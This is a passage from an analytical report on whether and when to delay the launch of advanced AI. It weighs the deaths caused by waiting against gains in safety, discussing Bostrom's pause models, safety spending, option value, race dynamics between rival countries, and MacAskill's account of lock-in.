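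Bostrom expects the effects of concern for relatives to roughly cancel out. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch might prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for hers. This argument doesn't cover unborn descendants, who can't return anyone's concern. When readers raised the wish that the world not end, Bostrom answered that it belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

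The person-affecting view can include this wish. Suppose living people value humanity's long survival as much as the 1,400 years they might gain for themselves. Anyone who died during the wait would lose only the personal half of this total, since humanity could survive without them. At the actual death rate, the break-even improvement is then about 0.3 percentage points, roughly midway between the person-affecting and impersonal figures (own arithmetic). The more people care about humanity's survival, the closer the break-even improvement gets to 0.08.

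Another reader objected that, by this reasoning, previous generations would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. A gamble passes Bostrom's now-or-never test only if its chance of success is at least about 3%, so not every such gamble would pass. But repeated gambles would be disastrous even at much better odds. If five generations in a row each took a 50% risk of extinction, humanity would have only about a 3% chance of surviving them all (own arithmetic).

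Bostrom said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his own view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to study the parts separately. Haggstrom anticipated this kind of defence and rejected it. He says Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the other analysis for a future that may never come.

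### Imposing the risk

A patient can consent to dangerous surgery, but nobody can consent on behalf of eight billion people. Haggstrom considers it a serious fault that Bostrom's paper never discusses consent. He admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can study the likely results of an operation without deciding who should have the final say. The analysis might help patients choose, whoever has the right to decide. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but in making it Bostrom concedes that a gain in average life expectancy doesn't by itself give anyone permission to impose the risk.

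Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die at the launch. On this reading, killing 96% of people so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years would pass the now-or-never test, since average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Almost everyone would consider this monstrous. One could reply that killing people deliberately is worse than letting a risky technology go ahead, or that it is fairer for everyone to face the same odds. Both replies appeal to something other than life expectancy, and a critic of the launch can do the same.

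Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. They estimate what living people would gain or lose from a launch date, but don't settle whether anyone may choose that date for them.

### What safety is worth to the living

The person-affecting view supports large spending on safety, even though it gives more weight to speed than the impersonal view does. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. Jones calculates that, at that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US economic output per person. If the risk would come in the next 10 to 20 years, it could justify spending 5–10% of income a year to avoid it.

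How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his main example, Jones assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's economic output would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, even if future generations are given no weight. Jones compares this with the United States' response to Covid-19, when it lost about 4% of a year's output by cutting back economic activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

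Because nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them, it was best to spend nothing, either because the risk was very low or because money did little to reduce it. Counting as many future people as there are people alive today raised the average to 18.4%.

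Jones assumes that AI will be developed and doesn't consider delaying it, but his model can be used to compare delay with spending on safety. Suppose the arrival risk is 20%, as in the running example, and money reduces it as effectively as in his main example. Spending 1% of output a year for the ten years before the arrival would then raise the chance of success by about 0.7 percentage points (own arithmetic). A one-year delay has to raise that chance by about 0.5 points to break even at the actual death rate, whereas the spending would raise it by more without postponing anyone's treatment.

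## What an extra year of preparation buys

In the running example, a one-year delay must raise the chance of a good arrival by about 0.08 percentage points to outweigh another year of background risk, or by about 0.5 points to outweigh the deaths of people now alive. Most disputes about delay are about whether a year would do this. The gain in the five-term account is Δp·W, so with W at 100 million units, each percentage point is worth a million units.

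Nobody has measured Δp. Most of the models assume that safety work removes a certain share of the remaining risk each year. The rise in the chance of a good arrival is then that share multiplied by the current risk. Starting from the running example's 20%, a year buys the following (own arithmetic):

| Share of the risk removed in the year | Rise in the chance of a good arrival, in percentage points | Gain in units |
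|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 20,000 |
| 0.4% | 0.08 | 80,000 |
| 2.5% | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| 10% | 2 | 2 million |
| 50% | 10 | 10 million |

Bostrom tries rates from zero to 99% a year, including some he calls perhaps unrealistically extreme, to see how the results vary. At 10%, a year's delay in the running example gains 2 million units from safety and loses about 80,000 to background risk and the later start, a net gain of about 1.9 million. At 0.1%, the same delay does more harm than good (own arithmetic).

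### What makes a year productive

Waiting makes a technology safer only if somebody uses the time. Engineers can fix faults and test how dangerous the system still is. Bostrom treats these as separate benefits, because a test can be valuable even if it doesn't change the system. Governments can also use the year to train inspectors, write liability rules or negotiate with rivals.

Preparation often helps only once it is finished. Suppose a government needs 18 months to set up an inspectorate, and the technology will arrive in 12. A three-month delay achieves nothing, because the inspectors still won't be ready. A six-month delay gives them enough time, and a twelve-month delay adds little. The average value of a month of delay can therefore be a poor guide to the value of one more month.

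Whether protective work also slows down matters as much as the length of the delay. If a method for detecting faults is two years away and the technology is one year away, delaying only the technology by a year lets the two arrive together. If both are delayed by a year, the method still arrives a year after the technology. Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, either by delaying the dangerous ones or by accelerating the protective ones. In this example, doubling the speed of work on the detection method would also make the two arrive together, without postponing medical treatments that depend on the technology. Delay is most useful when more money can't speed up the protective work much.

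### Why the calendar misleads

How much preparation an extra year adds depends on how many researchers are working that year. Suppose the technology is four years away and the amount of safety work doubles every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 8 in the fourth, for a total of 15. If the work keeps doubling during a one-year delay, the fifth year adds 16 units and more than doubles the total. If the amount of work were the same every year, the fifth year would increase the total by only a quarter.

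However, the work may be growing because the technology is improving, since better AI attracts more funding and gives researchers better tools. In that case, halting the technology also halts the growth. In the same example, a one-year halt after the first year adds another year at 1 unit, for a total of 16, while a halt after the fourth year adds another year at 8 units, for a total of 23 (own arithmetic). This favours a late pause, even before considering what researchers can learn from the finished system.

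If AI systems do much of the research, they might get far more done in a year than researchers do today, but some steps would still take time. A project might need 12 months of analysis and then 12 months of watching how a system behaves in use. If AI did the analysis ten times as fast, the project would take about 13 months instead of 24. At a hundred times the speed, it would still take more than 12 (own arithmetic). People may also have to check the results slowly if the reliability of the AI systems doing the research is in doubt.

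Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario called Plan A, in which countries pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI systems already outperform the best human experts. These systems are cheaper and faster than people, and their number doubles once or twice a year, so a one-year pause would at least double the available research workforce. But Rodriguez and Cox also report the view that alignment, or making an AI's aims match people's, is probably solvable, though not in three months. If so, extra workers can replace only part of the time needed to solve it. Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if the problem remains unsolved.

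### When to take the year

In his multi-stage model, Bostrom assumes that an extra year is worth more at some times than at others. Before the system exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the work. Bostrom expects this to bring rapid progress at first, then diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

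The table below lists the stages in one version of the model. The last column applies them to the running example, with an arrival risk of 20% on the day the system is ready (own calculation).

| Stage after the system exists | Length | Share of risk removed per year | Arrival risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
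| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly towards zero |

The first year of waiting after the system exists raises the chance of a good arrival by 8.6 percentage points, which is worth 8.6 million units. The second year adds 1.3 points, the third 0.5 and the eighth less than 0.2. An extra year before the system exists, at 5% progress, would add only 1 point. On these assumptions, the first year after the system exists is worth nearly nine times as much as a year just before (own arithmetic).

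How long to wait depends on whose interests count. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and no weight on ordinary deaths, waiting is worthwhile for about 33 years. For people now alive, at the actual world death rate and without discounting, waiting is worthwhile for only 1.3 years, until fast progress ends (this report's calculation).

Bostrom calculates how long a pause would be best for people now alive. He assumes a 2.5% death rate, a 3% discount rate, a quality of life that doubles after launch, and diminishing returns to extra life. The starting risk is the chance of catastrophe if the system were launched today, without further safety work. Some of his results follow.

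| Time until the system exists, and yearly safety progress until then | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It exists already | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years, at 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years, at 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years, at 10% | No pause | No pause | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

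Pauses are shorter when the system is further away because earlier safety work has already removed much of the risk. If that work cuts the risk by 10% a year, a starting risk of 50% falls to about 6% after twenty years (own arithmetic).

In Bostrom's results, the best pause often ends after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which safety progress slows. These lengths come largely from the stages he chose, and he offers no data for those stages. His more general advice, to wait while safety is improving quickly and launch once that improvement slows, depends much less on them.

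The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. If the system exists already and the starting risk is 20%, doubling the death rate cuts the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. Bostrom thinks nearly finished AI could raise the death rate, for instance by making biological weapons easier to produce. If medicine instead lowered the death rate to the level he expects after a good launch, the best pause would stay at 1.3 years with a 3% discount rate but rise to 5.1 years with a 1.5% rate.

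Bostrom also considers what would happen if people could choose how soon the system is ready, and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the starting risk is 20% and the system is five years away, with 5% yearly progress until then, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which means launching 3.7 years before the system would normally be ready. If the starting risk is 80%, the best launch date is 2.2 years after the system would normally be ready.

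For a starting risk of 20%, this advice favours a delay just before launch and opposes one several years earlier. It also assumes that the burst of progress will be just as large if the system arrives before researchers have done most of their preparation, and that someone will be able to hold the finished system back. Either assumption may be wrong.

### How a pause can go wrong

A pause that comes too early may make a later one harder. Bostrom worries that people would decide the early pause had been pointless and refuse to repeat it when it would help more. In the multi-stage example, a one-year pause gains 1 point before the system exists and 8.6 points afterwards. By this report's arithmetic, the early pause therefore does more harm than good if it reduces the chance of the later one by more than about 12 percentage points.

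Even a failed campaign for a pause can have this effect. If campaigners predict disaster and the technology goes ahead without one, people may ignore the next warning. Strong advocacy could also provoke the industry into playing down the risks and sidelining safety researchers. Some campaigners might turn violent, leaving both sides too hostile to agree on careful rules.

Bad rules can slow useful products without making dangerous ones safer. Bostrom fears that companies would spend time filling in forms when they should be reducing risk. Developers might also move to less cooperative countries, and the system needed to enforce a strict ban could become a tool of repression. Any of these could make Δp negative, even if the engineers who remained used the extra year well.

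Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign for a pause might also do good. Governments could increase funding for safety research because it seems an easier compromise, or start preparing for advanced AI more seriously. He lists possible effects without giving probabilities, so his list is a reason to estimate the side effects of each proposal but can't prove that pauses in general are harmful.

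### Waiting in order to learn

An extra year can also be valuable because it lets people learn more before doing something they can't undo. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this gives waiting a value of its own, now usually called option value. If a dam would permanently flood a valley, for example, waiting a year lets people build it only if it still looks worthwhile.

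The running example can show how this works over two periods. Suppose a system has been built, and there is a 20% chance that it contains a fatal fault. A year of testing would show for certain whether the fault is there, and engineers could repair it in half of the cases within the same year. If they couldn't, nobody would launch the system. The background risk is 0.1%, and the value of a future without the technology is small enough to ignore. The choices are as follows (own arithmetic):

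| Policy | Chance of a good arrival if humanity survives the year | Expected value in millions of units |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 80% | 80.0 |
| Wait a year, then launch whatever the tests show | 80% | 79.9 |
| Wait a year, then launch only if the system is sound or repaired | 90% | 89.9 |

The option value is the difference between the last two rows, or about 10 million units. The delay is the same length in both, so all of this value comes from being willing to act on the results. A government that announces a one-year pause with a fixed launch date at the end gives up this value.

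The tests also need to lead to something better than launching the faulty system. If engineers could never repair the fault, finding it would spare people now alive from an early death but would hardly raise the long-run total, because the good future would still be unattainable. But the tests don't have to be very good. If half of all faults could be repaired, a test that found only 1 fault in 125 would make up for the background risk. To make up for the deaths of people now alive, it would have to find about 1 in 20 (own arithmetic, assuming no false alarms).

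In the valley example, only building the dam is irreversible. Waiting for a technology has irreversible effects too, because people who die during the year can't benefit from a later launch. The option value of waiting therefore has to be weighed against those losses.

### Tests that can be wrong

Bostrom adds imperfect tests to his multi-stage model. The people in charge don't know how dangerous the system is when it is first ready. They consider seven levels of risk equally likely, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk at that moment.

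By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64% (own arithmetic). This kind of test can reveal a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

Bostrom compares the best policy that responds to the tests with the best fixed pause. In the stages used above, with the system already available, the results are as follows:

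| Moderate-stage safety progress | Average pause without tests | Average pause with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |

Testing leads to a longer average wait and a safer launch in the 5% case, while in the 10% case it allows an earlier launch at a slightly higher average risk. In both cases, the tests make people about 3 to 4% better off on the model's scale. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to the tests being rare and weak. By this report's calculation, only two tests happen in the first 1.3 years of these stages. He also leaves out how test results would help engineers decide what to fix next.

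Not knowing a system's risk causes delay even if the system turns out to be safe. In the 5% case, a system with a true starting risk of only 1% is still delayed by an average of 1.4 years, compared with 8.9 years for a system with a starting risk of 99%. A fixed date would delay both systems by the same amount.

Society can also keep learning about a technology's dangers after launch. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, studies a society that learns about these dangers over time and can adopt the technology in some industries before others. The paper finds that it is usually best to adopt the technology gradually, at an increasing pace. If the potential damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a disaster would then destroy more.

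Setting different delays for different uses could replace a one-year delay for everyone with several years for hospitals or power grids and none for low-risk uses. This suits dangers that can be contained by limiting where the technology is used. If one copy of a system could cause a global catastrophe, restricting it to a few industries would offer much less protection.

### When a rival may go first

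Waiting to learn is useful only if nobody else launches the technology in the meantime. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Tan argues that the danger of a global catastrophe doesn't deter either country from going first.

In his model, a launch is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the prize is worth V, and the country that launched gets all of it except a share S, which goes to its rival. If it isn't safe, each country suffers a loss of D. Launching costs I. The expected payoffs are:

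Leader: (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

Follower: S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines. A country deciding whether to lead or follow compares the two, so the term cancels.

Suppose π is 80%, V is 100, D is 1,000, I is 10 and the winner takes everything. The leader expects to lose 130 and the follower expects to lose 200. Each country therefore prefers to lead, even though both would be better off if nobody launched. If D is ten times as large, the expected losses rise to 1,930 and 2,000, but leading is still better by 70 (own arithmetic).

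With the original figures, leading is better than following whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but leading has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the suicide region. A larger catastrophe widens the gap by raising only the upper threshold.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. Holding back avoids the catastrophe, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AI race he describes, holding back only changes who causes the catastrophe.

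The temptation to go first is even stronger if each country believes it is the more careful one, though at most one of them can be right. Tan calls the extra incentive the saviour premium, which equals D multiplied by the difference between the two countries' chances of a safe launch. If a country thinks its own chance is 80% and its rival's is 75%, the premium is 50, and the advantage of leading rises from 70 to 120. It would then launch first even if the prize were worth nothing (own arithmetic). The more it fears a catastrophe, the larger the premium.

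These results assume that the rival will launch anyway, at the same level of risk. If the rival would also wait a year if the first country did, with π then at 90% and equal chances of winning, each could expect to lose 60 rather than 130 (own arithmetic). Waiting becomes valuable again when each side's decision to wait affects the other's. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which countries choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. Cooperation is stable in that model if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that his model covers a race already under way.

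Tan's thresholds also come from comparing payoffs at the moment of launch, and he leaves the best time to launch to future research. The model explains why a country that expects its rival to launch tomorrow might launch today, but it doesn't establish that countries are in that position now.

If they are, some agreements could change the incentives. An earlier draft, *The Suicide Region* (Tan 2025), discusses several:

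- **Liability.** The country or firm that launches would face an extra loss of its own if the system proved unsafe. That loss would not cancel, so a greater danger would again be a reason to wait.
- **Sharing the prize.** A guaranteed share for the follower makes losing the race less frightening. With the figures above, the follower would need about 49% of the prize to close the gap completely (own arithmetic).
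- **Verification.** A leader that knows its rival is far behind can safely take time for tests. But a country that learns its rival is about to finish might rush out an unsafe system first.

The draft also argues that a limited disaster wouldn't slow the race by itself. Everyone might conclude from it that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but this raises D, which cancels out. The disaster would help if it led governments to adopt measures like these.

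A country or firm with a short lead can still reduce the risk on its own. In the multi-stage example, the arrival risk falls by about 6 points, from 20% to 14%, in the first 3.6 months after the system is ready (own arithmetic). Bostrom thought a leading AI developer might have a lead of roughly that length. If two countries are level, he suggests they could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres are idle.

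Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* warns that competition can cancel out safety progress, because a rival may respond to a safer technique by launching sooner. Δp should therefore measure the change in risk on the day somebody actually launches.

### Stated estimates

People who put numbers on delay are often answering different questions. Some estimate how much risk a year would remove, and others say how much it would have to remove to be worth the wait. The second figure is a kind of price, and in online debates about pausing AI, participants have named very different ones:

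| Lowest risk reduction that would justify a year's delay, in percentage points | Basis |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | One participant's own view, counting deaths during the delay but no outside dangers |
| 0.01 | Another participant's guess at what society would endorse |
| 0.1 | The first participant's view once outside dangers are included |
| Closer to 1 than to 0.1 | A further participant's reading of common-sense morality |

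The participant whose view appears in the last row argued that societies seem to care most about people now alive, because they spend far more on health care than on preventing human extinction. The first participant replied that societies also spend little on slowing ageing, and that people care more about children growing up than about old people living longer. Both were describing common-sense morality, and current spending doesn't show which description is more accurate.

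The best time to launch depends heavily on how much harm waiting does. In an online discussion headed *The go/no-go model is not meant to show...*, a reader of Bostrom's paper complained about a case with a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year. Under Bostrom's simpler model, the best time to launch in that case is when the risk is still 32%. Another year would then remove about 1.6 points of risk, too little to make up for deaths at the 2.5% rate he assumes. At the actual world death rate, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 12%, or to about 2% if the 0.1% background risk is the only harm from waiting (own arithmetic).

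Estimates of how much a delay would reduce the risk vary just as much. The participant whose threshold was 0.1 points thought that a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk. If the risk starts at 20%, that is an average reduction of 2 points a year (own arithmetic), enough to justify the delay at any threshold in the table. The participant who favoured a threshold near 1 point doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, but admitted to having said little to support this.

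If the important faults appear only in the finished system, an early delay gives researchers little to work on, and faster progress afterwards may take away some of the time gained. But the same reasoning is an argument for pausing once the system exists, so it doesn't show that every delay would be nearly useless. To show that, we would need evidence that researchers make little progress even when they can study the real system.

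Some people would delay even if the risk stayed the same, since a catastrophe in eleven years is better than a catastrophe in ten. For people now alive, at the actual death rate and with a 1,400-year life expectancy after a good arrival, such a delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a good arrival is below about 10% (own arithmetic).

One calculation posted online counts the extra time a delay gives people AI would have killed, but ignores the people it would have saved. It uses an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which implies that donors can save a day of life for about 50 cents. On that basis, it values a one-day delay at about $500 million if AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. In the running example, a year's delay gives the world's population about 8 billion more years of life under the old conditions. The 45 million additional deaths take away about 63 billion years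 (own arithmetic).

Agreement on how much risk reduction would justify a year of delay may matter less for policy than these disputes suggest. One participant argued that even if each year of delay had to reduce risk by a full percentage point, far more delay and safety spending would be justified than governments are likely to undertake. The participant estimated about a 7% chance that governments would do nearly that much.

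## How a year can change which future follows

Even if the technology would arrive safely this year or next, a one-year delay may still matter, because a different group may control the technology by then, under different laws. The term p·ΔW in the five-term account covers such changes in the future that follows a good arrival.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines an extreme case in which Stalin, in the 1950s, could upload his mind to a computer or train an AI to imitate him closely, then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely. Stalin died in March 1953, so he could have used the technology if it had arrived that January, but not if it had arrived a year later.

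A permanent Stalinist regime would probably count as an existential catastrophe, so avoiding one would belong under Δp, the change in the chance of a good arrival. The effect of a war that led engineers to skip safety tests would also belong there. ΔW covers the smaller differences between futures that all count as good.

Those differences may still add up to a great deal. Bostrom proposed, as a rule of thumb, that people concerned with humankind as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Beckstead replies that this rule doesn't follow from the size of the future, because making the future a hundredth or a millionth better may be much easier than preventing a catastrophe. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi likewise ask why only drastic losses should count.

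### When the curve changes shape

A pure delay is the wrong model if the technology arrives in different circumstances, because the curve then changes shape as well as shifting later. It may be higher or lower, or rise at a different speed.

Ord describes two simple ways to change its height. A gain raises the curve by the same amount at every later moment, so its value is that amount multiplied by the length of the future. An enhancement raises the curve by the same percentage at every later moment, so its value is that percentage of the whole future. If v(t) is the baseline trajectory, a one-year delay that also changes the height gives

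v*(t) = a·v(t − 1) + b

from the arrival onwards, where a is the enhancement and b is the gain. A pure delay has a = 1 and b = 0.

Better treatment of animals on Earth might be a gain, because its value wouldn't grow if people settled other planets. A better moral understanding might be an enhancement, because it could improve whatever people did, wherever they lived. In the running example, the flow after a good arrival stays at 100 units a year, so a gain of 1 unit a year equals an enhancement of 1%. Either would add a million units over a million years. Allowing for the 80% chance of a good arrival, the expected value is 800,000 units, which is 10,000 times the expected loss from starting a year late (own arithmetic).

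Ord points out that an enhancement affects expected value in the same way as a reduction in existential risk, because both multiply the value of the whole future. A 1% enhancement is worth as much as raising the chance of a good arrival from 80% to 80.8% (own arithmetic).

*Past and future trajectory changes*, an online essay, requires changes like these to be extremely long-lasting, morally significant and not inevitable. Beckstead's examples illustrate the last condition. Somebody else would have invented the light bulb if Thomas Edison hadn't. But a particular group of men wrote the US Constitution, which could easily have been different and is now hard to change.

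Ord says that real attempts to speed up progress would advance some areas more than others, and that these uneven effects could matter more in the long run than the speed-up itself. The same should be true of delaying a technology, since politics and moral debate continue in the meantime.

### Small events and large outcomes

Beckstead describes path-dependence as occurring when the world could easily have been arranged one way, but past events led to another arrangement that is now hard or impossible to leave. His standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. The layout suited the makers of early typewriters, many people learned to use it, and sharing one layout was convenient. Another layout could have become the standard, but switching later would have meant retraining everybody.

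The economist W. Brian Arthur explained such cases through increasing returns, meaning that a product becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railways, which gain more from a track gauge that more of their connecting lines use. An early lead therefore attracts more users, who increase the lead.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, identified four features of markets like this. The outcome can be inefficient even if every buyer chooses rationally. Ordinary policies can't always change the outcome once market shares have settled. Knowing what buyers want and what sellers can supply isn't enough to predict it. Small early events also don't always average out the way chance results do in a long series of coin tosses.

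A simple version of this process is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one white, so the next draw is more likely to be red too. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

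Let n be the number of balls now in the urn and s the share that are red. The expected share after the next draw is still s, because a colour with more balls gains new ones only in proportion to its share. The expected final share is therefore s too. If someone adds one extra red ball, the share of red rises from s to (sn + 1)/(n + 1), so the expected final share rises by

(1 − s)/(n + 1)

Here is the effect of one extra red ball in an evenly split urn (own arithmetic, in percentage points):

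| Balls already in the urn | Rise in red's expected final share | Rise in red's chance of ending with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 25 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.3 |

An event that would have had a large effect at the beginning has very little once the urn holds many balls. The last column falls more slowly, so a late event can still matter in a close contest if everything depends on which side finishes ahead. But if red already has 600 of 1,000 balls, it is almost certain to keep its majority, and an extra ball makes practically no difference.

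Adding a ball changes the expected share, but a year's delay only allows more draws, which leave the expected share unchanged. Waiting therefore brings no expected improvement in this model unless the year's events favour the better side for some other reason.

In other urn models, the leading colour is added with a probability greater than its share. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a general model in which the chance of adding a colour can be any function of its current share. *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) studies systems of this type, in which early random fluctuations determine which of several possible long-run structures emerges.

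*Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* (Franchini and Balzan, 2022) describes a version with two products. Each new customer asks an odd number of earlier customers what they bought, then copies the majority. With enough customers, one product is almost certain to end up with the whole market. If each customer asks three others, a product with 60% of past sales has about a 65% chance of making the next sale, and one with 90% has about a 97% chance (own arithmetic). Under this rule, a delay favours whichever product is already ahead.

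Expectations can strengthen the effect. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that a market can be more likely to get stuck with one technology when buyers consider what later buyers will choose. For example, governments that expect one country's AI systems to become the standard may adopt them early and so help make them the standard. A delay that affected only that country could change both its lead and those governments' expectations.

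### Why positions may harden when the technology arrives

The long-run outcome is most sensitive to timing just before positions become fixed. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that this could happen soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He accepts that civilisation has always been in flux, but says this doesn't show that it will remain so, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot.

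Lock-in usually means a state of affairs that, once reached, is very unlikely to be reversed. MacAskill prefers a broader definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if, before that time, people were notably uncertain about how it would turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer outcomes remain likely. The feature may keep changing. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, but the world's long-run prospects might still depend on which country it was. On this definition, there is no sharp line between lock-in and strong path-dependence.

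AGI could make lock-in easier by letting people control what happens after they die. In MacAskill's main example, a dominant power trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and builds its military and police robots to obey that constitution. The power keeps copies of the AGI in several places and, as later versions learn and change, reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could inspect the other's systems.

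Leaders might also live indefinitely, or design their successors. MacAskill expects most new minds to be AIs, whose makers will choose what the AIs want. A dictator with this power might not need much surveillance, because citizens designed to approve of the regime would never rebel. Free societies face a milder form of the problem. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older generations die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, people could stop it by designing the next generation to share their morals.

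Those in power would also face fewer surprises that could upset their plans. Better forecasting would help them avoid mistakes, and new inventions would eventually become rare because most of the possible ones would already exist. A dominant country would have no rival to overthrow it. MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen, but he expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, mostly through changes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

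Lock-in could also begin before the technology needed to make it permanent exists. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably hold power for 10 years. During that time, it finds a way to keep power for another 20 years, and during those 20, for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power (our calculation).

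A one-year delay can determine whether a government gets to use a technology to extend its rule. Suppose the government is secure for ten years. If the technology arrives after nine and a half years, the government can use it, but a year later someone else may be in office. However, if the government can entrench itself with existing surveillance tools, the delay gives it more time to do so.

### What may be different a year later

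MacAskill doesn't apply his argument to a one-year delay. To apply it, we need to ask which conditions could change within a year and in which direction. The reasoning here is my own except where I cite a source.

A one-year delay may change which developer or country leads. MacAskill thinks even a small lead could become decisive, because AI abilities might grow faster and faster once AI systems do the research. A six-month lead makes a developer's systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if abilities double every year, but 64 times as capable if they double every month (own arithmetic).

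Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and the gap changes each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of six months. The leader has about an 84% chance of finishing first if the technology is one year away, and about a 76% chance if it is two years away. But if the technology is ten years away, a one-year delay lowers the leader's chance by only about half a percentage point (own arithmetic). A delay shortly before the technology arrives therefore helps the follower much more than an early one, unless increasing returns are strong enough to widen the gap.

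A year's delay might let the follower catch up with the leader. That is good if the follower would govern the technology better, or if neither side has much of a lead when the technology arrives, so they have to bargain. It is bad if the leader is more responsible. But the leader might also use the year to build more chip factories and attract more of the best researchers, so that the follower drops out. Which of these happens could depend on whether luck or accumulated advantages mostly decide the race.

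A one-year delay may also change how widely power is spread. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but serious risk that AGI will radically concentrate the global economy and break democratic and egalitarian institutions. With another year, governments could pass competition laws, distribute shares in AI companies or agree on who may use the most powerful systems. Smaller countries could build their own computing centres.

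Wealth may also become more concentrated during that year. The Forethought essay considers a future in which people could settle other star systems and defend them much more easily than rivals could attack. Whoever held a star system at the start could then keep it indefinitely. If governments auctioned the star systems, the richest bidders would get the most. Suppose a company owns a tenth of the world's wealth and grows by 20% a year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 5%. After one more year, it owns about 11.3% (own arithmetic). If the auction were held then, the company could buy an extra 1.3% of the stars and keep them for as long as they lasted. But another year might also give governments time to agree on fairer rules than an auction.

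MacAskill opposes extreme concentration of power because people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and nobody can make them listen to opposing arguments. A dictatorship also loses the gains that groups with different moral views can make by trading with each other. But *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) suggests that if someone discovered a cheap way to destroy humanity, it could help to have one actor strong enough to stabilise the world. A delay that let many countries catch up might therefore make the future less safe, even if it made it fairer.

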